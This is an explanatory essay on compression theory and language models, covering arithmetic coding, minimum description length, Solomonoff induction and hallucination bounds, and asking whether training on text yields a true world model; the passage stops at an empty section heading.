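# Compression as an account of intelligence in language models, and whether the shortest explanation is a true world model

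## The claims and the ideas they rest on

The round-earth argument concerns what language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from predicting text. People write about time zones, flight times, ships dropping below the horizon and the curved shadow that crosses the moon in an eclipse. The fact that the earth is round explains all of these, while a flat-earth account needs a separate explanation for each. The round earth is therefore the shorter explanation, and a model that has to describe all this text in as few bits as possible should end up with it. If the same holds for other subjects, training on text moves a model towards the truth.

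The argument runs together three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Claim A: a language model is a compressor, that is, a means of storing text in fewer bits and recovering it exactly.
- Claim B: compressing well is intelligence, or at least produces it.
- Claim C: the shortest description of a large corpus (the body of text on which a model trains) contains a consistent and therefore true model of the world.

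Claim A is a theorem. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives a proof in which the compressed text is at most two bits longer than the model's probabilities imply. The paper calls the link between compression and intelligence a hypothesis.

That link is claim B, which has long had supporters. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression", and the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, cite more than a dozen works from information theory and AI research that take a similar view. They themselves reject the claim that understanding and compression are the same thing. On their account, someone who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts fit together. The model lets them make predictions, and this allows compression because they don't need to store separately what they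 can predict.

The "therefore" in Claim C is open to dispute. A world model is an internal representation of how things in some domain are related, from which one can predict many separate facts. It can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a book of sums contains false answers. If each is wrong in its own way, the errors are random. They follow no rule, so a compressor has to store them one at a time. If the author forgot to carry the one in every sum, the errors are coherent. They all follow a single rule, which is about as short as the rule for correct addition. The round-earth argument works against random errors, but it is much less clear whether it works against coherent ones.

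In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, Romain Brette objects to the premise that the corpus is consistent. He argues that if it contains both the claim that the earth is round and the claim that it is flat, the trained model will give either answer depending on how a user cues it. The cue may be a source label, which is anything in the text that reveals what kind of speaker is talking and so which claims to expect next, such as the page heading "Flat Earth Society newsletter".

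### What a word costs

The code length of some data is the number of bits needed to write it down so that a reader can recover it exactly. An event of probability p has an ideal code length of log2(1/p) bits, so less likely events have longer codes. For example, three tosses of a fair coin have a 1/8 probability of producing a particular sequence, which gives that sequence an ideal code length of 3 bits.

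A model that has just read "the earth is" might give "round" a probability of 0.9 and "flat" a probability of 0.02. If the next word is "round", encoding it takes log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. If the next word is "flat", encoding it takes log2(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, which is about 37 times as many. The number of bits depends on which word the author wrote, and the shape of the planet affects it only by influencing what authors write.

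Cross-entropy loss is the average code length per token under the model's predictions. A token is a word or a piece of one. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their code lengths are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the loss is 2 bits per token. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model only predicts text, adjusts the model's weights to lower this average. Because models split text into tokens differently, researchers who compare them often divide the total code length by the number of characters instead. If the three-token text is twelve characters long, its 6 bits come to 0.5 bits per character.

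The loss has a floor. For text drawn from a distribution D and a model M, the expected loss splits into two parts:

cross-entropy(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

H(D) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have an average length below it. KL(D ‖ M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra average code length caused by errors in the model's probabilities, and it is zero only when they match the distribution exactly.

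This complicates claim C, because a perfect compressor of human writing would keep predicting falsehoods at the rate at which people write them. If writers follow "the earth is" with "flat" one time in fifty, and nothing earlier in the text shows which writers these are, the best possible predictor gives "flat" a probability of 0.02. A model that gave it zero probability would have no finite code for the first sentence that continued that way. A defender of claim C can still assert that the model contains the true account and uses it to predict both true and false sentences.

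### Arithmetic coding

A word may carry only 0.15 bits of information, but a message can only be sent in whole bits. Arithmetic coding, which Pasco and Rissanen each published in 1976, solves this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for language models.

The encoder starts by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next. The model then computes new probabilities with that token added to the text, and the encoder divides the kept slice in the same way.

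For the three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the first token's slice could be the lower half, from 0 to 1/2. The second token takes a quarter of that, leaving an interval 1/8 wide, say from 1/8 to 1/4. The third takes an eighth of that interval, leaving one 1/64 wide, say from 15/64 to 16/64. Only this sequence of three tokens leads to that interval, and the six binary digits 001111 identify it, since 0.001111 in binary is 15/64 and the next six-digit number up is 16/64. The message takes 6 bits, the sum of 1, 2 and 3 bits for the three tokens.

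Here the interval lined up with the grid of six-digit binary numbers. Usually it does not, so the encoder needs a grid fine enough for one cell to fit entirely inside the interval. A cell half as wide as the interval always fits, which accounts for one of the two extra bits. Rounding up to a whole number of digits can add up to one more. For an interval of exactly 1/64, the formula in Delétang and colleagues gives 7 bits, and the looser general bound in Mazor and colleagues allows 8. The extra bits are added once per message, so they are negligible for a text as long as a book.

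To decode, a second computer runs the same model and cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into the same slices. The slice that holds the number it received gives the first token. It feeds this token to the model, cuts again, and continues to the end. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), a study of how to run such systems fast, lists the tokeniser, context handling and coder settings among the things that must be identical on both computers for the text to come back intact.

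The last step in the proof of claim A uses the width of the final interval, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the compressed file is at most two bits longer than the sum of the tokens' negative base-2 log probabilities. Pretraining minimises this sum as its loss, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text, to within two bits per document.

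Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse, that a good compressor yields a good next-token predictor, but only for monotone compressors, whose codewords sort in the same order as the texts they encode. Arithmetic coding is monotone, but not every compressor is, so the popular claim that prediction and compression are the same thing is a little too strong in the direction from compression to prediction.

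Lossy and lossless compression are easy to confuse here. Princeton University's blog post *I am, myself, a lossy compression* observes that a model of some gigabytes can recall and recombine material from tens of terabytes of training text, and it attributes the model's ability to generalise to this compression. The compression is lossy because the text cannot be recovered from the weights alone. Claim A concerns lossless compression, in which the decoder has both the weights and a stream of bits that corrects the model's wrong predictions. The blog post's statement is a version of claim B, and the theorem does not cover it.

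### The shortest description

Cross-entropy measures how well one particular model describes the text. Claim C is about the shortest possible description. The standard measure of its length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops.

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates the link between regularity and compression with three strings of 10,000 bits each. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program that prints "0001" 2,500 times reproduces it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third, an intermediate case, has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other visible pattern. The rule for code length assigns 0.32 bits to each zero and 2.32 to each one, which shortens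 the string to roughly 7,200 bits. This third string is the most like ordinary text, where the regularities are real but leave a good deal undetermined.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the lengths differ by at most a constant, no matter how long the data is. When there is little data, the choice of language can still change which of two explanations is shorter.

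A worse problem is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose a program could. Then someone could write a second program that calls it, searches for the first string whose complexity exceeds a trillion bits, and prints that string. The second program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a trillion bits, which is a contradiction. (If the programs are longer than that, a larger number works.) Any ordinary compressor gives an upper limit on the complexity of a file, so one can show that one description is shorter than another. But one cannot in general show that a description is the shortest, so nobody could recognise the object that Claim C, read literally, is about.

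The minimum description length principle, or MDL, is a practical substitute. It tells a statistician to compare only hypotheses from some manageable set and to prefer the one that gives the shortest total description of hypothesis plus data. In its simplest form the description is a two-part code, which states the model first and then the data with the model's help, for a total length of

L(M) + L(D|M)

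Grünwald's example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Given the heights, the two-part code for the times consists of the coefficients of Newton's law, followed by the small deviations of each measured time from the predicted one. A straight line would take fewer bits to describe but would leave large deviations to encode. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are measurements would leave no deviations, but its coefficients would take up as much room as the table. The round-earth argument has the same form. A model that includes a round earth has a larger L(M) than one with no geography in it, so it shortens the total description only if it reduces L(D|M) by more than it adds to L(M).

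The training loss of a language model corresponds to L(D|M) and leaves out the bits needed to describe the weights. A prequential code avoids sending the weights. It transmits the data in pieces, encoding each one with a model trained on the earlier pieces, and the receiver trains an identical model as the pieces arrive.

MDL supports claim C less than its resemblance to Occam's razor suggests. Grünwald considers it an advantage of MDL that the method makes sense even if none of the hypotheses is true. A short description has captured regularities in the data and will tend to predict more data of the same kind well. If the data are what people say about the earth, those regularities are in what people say. Drawing conclusions about the earth itself requires a further premise about how people come to say what they do.

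### From Shannon to Sutskever

The idea that understanding something means being able to describe it briefly goes back, according to Mazor and colleagues, to two papers by Claude Shannon, from 1948 and 1951. Ray Solomonoff gave it its most general form in 1964. He proposed that the ultimate model of a sequence is the shortest program that prints it. He also devised an ideal predictor that averages over all computable predictors, giving one whose program is n bits long a weight of 2 to the power −n, so that short programs count most. Delétang and colleagues restate his result in terms of code length: however much data there is, the code length Solomonoff's predictor achieves never exceeds that of any computable predictor by more than the length of that predictor's program. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but in 1978 Jorma Rissanen, one of the inventors of arithmetic coding, published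 a related method that is workable, which became known as minimum description length (MDL).

Researchers later applied these ideas to building artificial intelligence. According to the survey *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), Matthew Mahoney proposed in 1999 that the test for AI should be how accurately a system predicts the next character of a text, arguing that doing this well requires understanding what the text means. He noted that the task is equivalent to compression and tested existing programs such as gzip on it. Marcus Hutter built a general theory of intelligent agents on Solomonoff's predictor, and since 2006 he has offered prize money for compressing an extract of Wikipedia. He also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Delétang and colleagues.

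Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the best-known recent statement of the case in March 2023. He was speaking on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, the day after the release of GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that training on next-word prediction looks like learning statistical correlations, but that to compress those correlations really well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text. He calls text "a projection of the world" and says that to compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

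Sutskever gave the example of a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network had been given no sentiment labels. He also imagined a detective novel that breaks off on its last page, just as the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name well, a reader has to have followed the plot. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he made the stronger claim that a network can be good at next-token prediction only if it grasps "the underlying reality" that gave rise to the text.

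The sentiment neuron doesn't fully support the thought experiment. It shows that a network trained to predict text can learn a property nobody labelled, but sentiment is a property of the reviews themselves. Whether the product was any good is a fact about the world outside the reviews, and the network could predict the reviews without learning it.

Sutskever presented the theory at the Simons Institute in Berkeley that summer, on 14 August according to the workshop programme on the blog Nuit Blanche (2023). A machine-made transcript appears in the forum post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He proposed joining two files end to end and compressing them together. A good enough compressor will use patterns in one file to shorten the other, and the number of bits this saves over compressing them separately measures the structure they share. This generalises the round-earth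 argument, where one file might hold flight schedules and the other eclipse tables.

The ideal compressor would be Kolmogorov's, which nobody can build. Sutskever suggested that training a large network approximates it, because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, is in effect a search through the small programs a network can implement. Larger networks come closer to the ideal. He said this explains what neural networks do "if you squint hard enough", and he allowed that the behaviour of GPT models can also be explained without compression, as learning the conditional distribution of text on the internet. As a separate test, he cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which image models that predicted the next pixel better also developed internal representations from which a simple classifier could more accurately identify what a picture showed.

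The forum question *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* reports that someone in the audience raised a disanalogy: the order of the data does not affect the Kolmogorov argument, but it does affect how a network trains.

Sutskever's claim is also narrower than some later uses of it. He asserts that a representation of the world forms inside the model, but not that prediction alone makes the model's output true. In his conversation with Huang, he distinguished what a network learns in pretraining from what it will go on to say. He said that pretraining teaches a model how a random piece of internet text would continue, and that a truthful assistant needs further training with human teachers.

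Miessler (2026) still makes the argument in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, where he quotes the 2023 remarks at length and relies largely on Sutskever's authority. Sutskever added a reservation that bears on claim B in his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (25 November 2025). He said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental thing.

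## What theory proves about prediction, compression and trained networks

In practice, language models compress text well and can also compress other kinds of data. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, combined several models with arithmetic coding and measured the size of the output. They used three 1 GB files: the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, greyscale patches from the ImageNet collection of photographs, and recordings of people reading audiobooks. The models could take in only a little data at a time, so the researchers cut each file into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one separately.

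Two of the models, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, had already learned from large amounts of text. The largest version of Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. The researchers also trained some very small transformers, the type of network language models use, on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

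| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
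| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although engineers designed those formats for images and audio. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla (43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech) than the table of results does, but the ranking is the same either way. Part of Chinchilla's gain on Wikipedia may be recall, because its training data included Wikipedia.

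The small transformer, which was trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and recordings when used to compress them. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the regularities of new data in its input without any change to its weights.

The last column counts the weights, at two bytes each, as part of the compressed file. Chinchilla's version of Wikipedia is then 140 times the size of the original.

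### From predictor to compressor and back

The paper's title, *Language Modeling is Compression*, implies that the conversion works in both directions. To turn a compressor into a predictor, Delétang and colleagues compress the text so far, which gives a length ℓ(x), and then compress it again with each possible next symbol b added. Each symbol gets a probability in proportion to

2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb))

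A symbol that adds 2 bits is therefore four times as likely as one that adds 4. The researchers used this method to generate the right halves of photographs with gzip, row by row, from the left halves. Neither gzip nor Chinchilla produced coherent pictures, but gzip's were much noisier.

Mazor and colleagues point out that this method can introduce an error at every symbol. Suppose each digit in a text of zeros and ones is 0 with probability 0.6. Compressed lengths come in whole bits, so the method can make the two digits equally likely or make one twice as likely as the other, but nothing in between. The closest it can get to 0.6 and 0.4 is 2/3 and 1/3, which adds about 0.014 extra bits per digit, or about 14,000 bits over a million digits.

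Their own construction avoids this build-up, but it needs a monotone compressor, whose codewords keep the dictionary order of the texts.

To turn a predictor into a compressor, they use arithmetic coding, with the slices for the possible texts laid out in dictionary order. To find a text's slice, the encoder needs the total probability of all the texts before it. It computes this total by adding, at each position, the probability of matching the text so far and then choosing a token that comes earlier in the order. The only loss is an overhead of at most two bits per text.

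A decoder can also be turned into a generator of text. The generator takes fair coin tosses as bits until they form a valid codeword, then decodes it. The tosses begin with any particular codeword of L bits with probability 2^−L, so the generator produces the corresponding text with at least that probability. Its loss on that text is therefore at most L bits, so the conversion adds no overhead.

The dictionary order matters for the last step, getting next-token probabilities from the generator. For example, suppose a language has only three texts, aa, ab and ba, with codewords 0, 10 and 11. Of the four equally likely outcomes of two coin tosses, 00 and 01 produce aa, 10 produces ab and 11 produces ba. The first three outcomes produce the texts that start with a, so the probability that the first letter is a is 3/4. Half of all outcomes produce aa, so after a first a, the probability that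 the next letter is also a is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

For texts of realistic length, there are too many outcomes to list. But a monotone code preserves order, so the outcomes that produce texts with the same beginning form an unbroken block. A program can find both ends of the block quickly by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Without that order, the outcomes could be scattered anywhere.

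Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no other method can avoid this condition. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no efficient program can reliably invert them. Modern cryptography depends on them, and researchers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, which one can build from a one-way function. The generator stretches a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose every text consists of these 2n bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decoder can recompute the 2n bits from it. The compressed text is n bits long, which equals the entropy of the text, so no code can be shorter on average.

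A language model reads from left to right, so it predicts the generator's output before it reads the seed. No efficient predictor can distinguish those 2n bits from coin tosses, so the model's loss is about 1 bit on each. When n is large, its total loss therefore exceeds the entropy by nearly n bits or more. A predictor that read the text backwards would have a loss of n bits on the seed and could then compute everything else.

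The slogan "compression is prediction" therefore holds for monotone compressors. For other compressors, a short output does not guarantee that anyone can extract a good predictor. Mazor and colleagues think this explains why researchers have had poor results building predictors from standard compressors. They acknowledge that the difference in computing power between those compressors and language models is another plausible explanation.

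The example also exposes a gap in claim C, which is that the existence of a short explanation doesn't guarantee that training finds it. These texts have a short and complete explanation, but an efficient left-to-right predictor can't use it. Ordinary writing isn't designed to hide its causes in this way, so the example doesn't show that a model would miss the shape of the earth.

### Counting the weights

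At 16 bits per weight, a network with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which seems far too large to count as a short description. In the Hutter Prize, contestants compress the same billion bytes of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues used, and the rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file. The winning entry of July 2026 takes up about 100 MB in total, a tenth of the original. Chinchilla compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size, which would beat that entry if its weights were not counted.

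The weights themselves hardly compress. Delétang and colleagues ran gzip and LZMA2 on the weights of a transformer with 38 million parameters, and this reduced them only to 92.2% and 89.1% of their original size, respectively.

Small networks show the trade-off that the minimum description length principle describes. A transformer with 200,000 weights reduces the Wikipedia file to 30.9% of its size, and one with 3.2 million weights reduces it to 17.7%, even counting the space its weights take up. Beyond a certain size, additional weights take up more space than they save, so the total starts to rise. The best network size increases with the size of the file.

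The figures in the table give a rough estimate of how much text a large network must compress to save more space than its weights take up. For every 100 GB of text like Wikipedia, Chinchilla's output is 14.7 GB smaller than LZMA2's, so it would need to compress about 950 GB to offset its 140 GB of weights. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights compresses the text to 10.2% of its original size. The larger version saves only another 1.9 GB per 100 GB, so it would need more than 6 TB of text to offset its additional 126 GB of weights.

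A prequential code avoids sending the network's weights, because the receiver trains an identical network as the text arrives. The total length is the size of the training script plus the loss on each batch of text when the network first sees it.

Delétang and colleagues did not use a prequential code, because it would have required training the network during both encoding and decoding. They cite a 2018 paper by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier for the finding that prequential codes compress better than two-part codes when a network has very many weights.

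Some round numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens, or 60 TB of raw text at four bytes per token, and the loss averages 2.6 bits per token over a single pass through it. The total is then

15 trillion × 2.6 bits = 39 trillion bits ≈ 4.9 TB

which is about 8% of the raw text. The early batches are expensive but hardly matter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained network that treats them all as equally likely pays almost 17 bits for each one. But if the first 10 billion tokens cost 5 bits more than the average, the excess comes to only about 6 GB.

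Even a two-part code would work well at this scale, because the 140 GB of weights would add less than 3% to the total. The size of the weights is a serious objection for a 1 GB file but not for a whole training corpus.

This shows that a large network can still be part of a short description, but not that its final weights are themselves a short description of the world. The prequential code consists of a script and a very long list of corrections to the network's predictions. Its length depends only on the losses, so two networks with equal losses throughout training would give the same total even if one had learned a rule and the other had memorized individual cases.

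### Does training favour short descriptions?

The training loss, L(D|M), does not include L(M), the length of the model's description. If a rule and a table of cases predict the corpus equally well, they have the same loss, but the rule is better under the minimum description length principle because it is shorter.

The round-earth argument depends on that preference. A flat-earth account with a long list of exceptions takes more bits to state, but a network with spare capacity can still store the exceptions. Any pressure towards the shorter account must come from something other than the loss, such as the network's limited size or the way gradient descent moves through the possible weights. Sutskever's suggestion that gradient descent searches for small programs is a hypothesis about the latter.

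Theory does explain why a short description would be useful. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of research on how language models work, discuss a 2025 result by Zakerinia and colleagues about networks that learn several tasks. The average error on new examples exceeds the error on the training examples by at most

√((L · ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2mn)

Here L is the number of bits needed to encode the networks for all the tasks together, n is the number of tasks, m is the number of examples for each, and p is the small probability that the bound fails. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. If the encoding takes a million bits and there are 100 million examples in total, the bound is about 0.06. Tasks that share structure have a shorter joint encoding, which makes the bound tighter.

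The result applies to networks that have a short encoding, but it doesn't establish that training produces one. It also assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A network that accurately predicts what flat-earthers write would generalise well in this sense.

A network can reach a low loss without storing much about the world in its weights. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained networks of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books. They varied only the context window, the amount of text a network can see at once. Performance on multiple-choice questions without supporting text improved as the window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

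Their explanation is that a network with a long window needs to store less in its weights because it can often find the information earlier in the same document. They also prove that lengthening the window never raises the minimum amount of information the weights must hold to reach a given error rate, because the network can always ignore the additional text. The proof concerns only this minimum, but the experiment suggests that the weights do hold less when the window is longer.

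Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial tasks and varied the number of worked examples in the context. For operations on single bits and on strings, more examples made the networks rely more on the context, so much that misleading examples lowered their accuracy towards chance. For arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples made no difference. The researchers argue that networks use the context when it offers a less complex solution. They estimate complexity from the average size of the gradients during training, so this is evidence that networks tend to use solutions that are easy to learn, which may not be the shortest to write down.

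### Does training approximate Solomonoff induction?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that training approximates Solomonoff's ideal predictor. If it did, training would supply the missing preference for short programs.

They start by writing a program that outputs a given string x and then continues it. The program has four parts: the model's weights together with the code to run them, the number of decoding steps, a random seed, and the arithmetic code for x. Since the weights don't change after training, Wan and Mei move them into the universal machine, the reference computer on which all programs run. Only the other three parts then count towards the program's length ℓ. For each string they add up the contributions of the programs with different seeds s:

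M̄(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(x, s))

Solomonoff's prior M(x) is a sum of the same form as M̄(x), but over all programs that produce x, so M̄(x) cannot exceed M(x). As training lowers the loss, the arithmetic code for x gets shorter and M̄(x) rises. Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates M.

The difficulty is that the proof moves the weights into the reference machine, so M̄ is compared with the Solomonoff prior for a machine that already contains the trained model. Changing the reference machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, but for a model with 70 billion weights that constant could be as much as a trillion bits. The same step would work for a network that had stored its corpus as a giant table. Its codes for the strings in the corpus would be very short, so by this measure it would approximate the prior extremely well. The proof therefore cannot count in favour of short explanations,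 because it leaves the length of the explanation out of the total.

The fact that M̄ rises and stays below M also does not show that the two are close. Any lossless compressor, including gzip, gives a lower bound on Solomonoff's prior, up to a constant factor, and a better compressor gives a higher bound.

Wan and Mei's second theorem is about individual predictions. For a context of t tokens, it relates the Solomonoff probability of the next token to P, the probability from the language model:

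M(next | context) ≈ M̄(next | context) ≈ t² / 4(t + 1)² × P(next | context)

The fraction is the same for every possible token, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The second approximation therefore recovers the model's predictions from M̄, but Wan and Mei built M̄ from that model. The theorem would only show something about Solomonoff induction if the first approximation held, which the proof assumes.

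Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) note in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes this.

Wan and Mei also tested using their theory to choose worked examples for prompts, preferring those where the model had little confidence in the correct answer. This improved classification of spam messages, emotions and news stories compared with choosing examples where the model was confident. The finding may be useful, but one can expect a model to learn more from harder examples without assuming that it approximates Solomonoff's prior.

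Zenil and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training fits whatever distribution the data come from. The loss gives no extra weight to short programs. On this view, a model trained on human writing approximates human writing. They mention that Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to teach networks universal prediction by training them on the output of universal Turing machines. That output can supply a preference for simple programs in a way that human writing doesn't.

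They also tested 26 versions of existing language models, with between 0.8 billion and 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits generated by a set of 177,591 programs, and recorded each model's probabilities for the next digit. They compared the models with the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, a simple method that predicts from how often each symbol has appeared so far.

A predictor that averages over many methods and gives this simple code a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log2(10), or 3.32 bits, behind it, however long the sequence. Solomonoff's predictor has the same kind of guarantee. After 24 symbols, all the models had exceeded this limit. The best was 4.5 bits behind the simple code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

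The 0.10 figure is somewhat arbitrary, since Solomonoff's predictor could give the code a smaller weight and fall further behind before levelling off. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits behind. The others kept falling further behind, which is stronger evidence against them.

The test may have made the models look worse than they are, for two reasons. The models put some of their probability on tokens that were not digits, which adds bits to the encoding however well they model the sequence. The versions tested also stored their weights at reduced precision, in some cases below 2 bits per weight. The result is good evidence that these models do not behave like Solomonoff's predictor in this setting, but weaker evidence about what pretraining does in general.

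Zenil and colleagues accept that networks can learn rules and carry out algorithms, but they object to the claim that minimising the loss is enough to guarantee this. They add that how much a learner can get out of data depends on its resources as well as on the data. Suppose one box in a row of 1,024 is marked. The full row contains 10 bits of information about the marked box's position. A learner that can open only half the boxes has an even chance of finding the marked one and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise, it narrows the position down to the other 512 boxes and gains 1 bit. Its average gain is therefore 5.5 bits.

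In a related result, Mazor and colleagues show that the shortest length to which an efficient monotone compressor can reduce a text is within 2 bits of the randomness the text appears to have when an efficient program predicts it bit by bit. For texts made with a pseudorandom generator, this apparent randomness can be far greater than the real entropy. A language model can use only the structure it can find with the computing power available, and the shortest description may contain more.

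### Facts without a pattern

Some facts cannot be shortened because they follow no rule. If all 365 days are equally likely, encoding a person's birthday takes log2(365), or about 8.5 bits, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help. A model could store the date in its weights, but that takes at least 8.5 bits too. Storing a birthday that the corpus mentions once therefore doesn't shorten a two-part code. If the corpus mentions it ten times, storing it can replace 85 bits with 8.5.

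In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays to explain why language models make confident false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their argument relies on classification, not code length. Imagine a test with equal numbers of true statements from the corpus and false statements chosen at random. One can use any language model to take the test by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

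error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model generates false statements. |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

For people whose birthdays the corpus never mentions, the test is guesswork, so the misclassification rate is high. There are 364 wrong dates for each correct one, so |V|/|E| is small. Pretraining also keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability up or down would reduce the loss, so the model would not be at a minimum.

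Good compression is therefore partly why models make false statements. When the context calls for a date that a model does not know, the model minimizes its average code length by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 days of the year. If it then generates text from those probabilities, it will name a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

The paper turns this into a bound that one can calculate from a corpus. The singleton rate is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For facts with no pattern, with at least 99% probability,

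error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and each question has 364 wrong answers. With a billion examples and δ close to zero, the error rate is at least about 19%. With a million examples the bound falls to about 8%, because the correction terms are larger. Kalai and colleagues also show that there is an efficient, perfectly calibrated method with an error rate of at most about 20% in the first case, so for large corpora the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

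The bound relies on Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate how often the next observation will be something new. If many birthdays appear once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The errors come from those missing birthdays, so the model need not be wrong about the ones that appear once.

The bound assumes that the training data contain no false statements, so it applies even to a truthful corpus. It concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" can avoid these errors, but its output no longer matches the distribution of the training text.

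Not all errors have this cause. Kalai and colleagues describe an older type of model that predicts each word from the two before it. Its prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" is the same as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back to affect it. If the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A better model can learn the very short rule that determines the right ending, but no improvement in the model would reveal an unrecorded birthday.

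A network's size limits how many patternless facts it can hold. A network with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each can hold at most 1.12 trillion bits. In the example with 15 trillion tokens, the code for the corpus came to 39 trillion bits, about 35 times as much, so the network could store at most a small part of that detail. Gan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that the number of facts a model can store grows linearly with its size.

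Repetition strongly influences what a network memorises. Gan and colleagues cite two studies from 2022, by Lee and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues, in which removing duplicate passages from the training data reduced memorisation. Shilov and colleagues found in 2024 that models can also memorise text by combining passages that only partly overlap.

Another 2024 study in the survey, by Schwarzschild and colleagues, uses compression to test for memorisation. It counts a passage as memorised if a much shorter prompt can make the model reproduce it. By this test, a model can memorise a false statement as easily as a true one. Storing a birthday that appears ten times saves as much space if all ten sources copied the same wrong date.

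## The round-earth argument worked out in bits

A model has to store birthdays one by one because nothing else in the text implies them. The round-earth argument is about facts that do imply one another. It has five steps:

1. Many statements depend on the same fact about the world. Flight times, time zones and reports of eclipses all depend on the shape of the earth.
2. It takes fewer bits to state that fact once and calculate the rest than to list every statement separately.
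3. A false account predicts some statements wrongly, and correcting each wrong prediction takes extra bits.
4. Training moves a model towards the shortest description of its corpus.
5. The trained model therefore contains the true account.

The claim about training is doubtful for real networks, because the loss leaves out the length of the model's own description. The claim is true by definition for an ideal compressor, but even then the conclusion needs several qualifications, which a calculation in bits makes clear.

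### Origins

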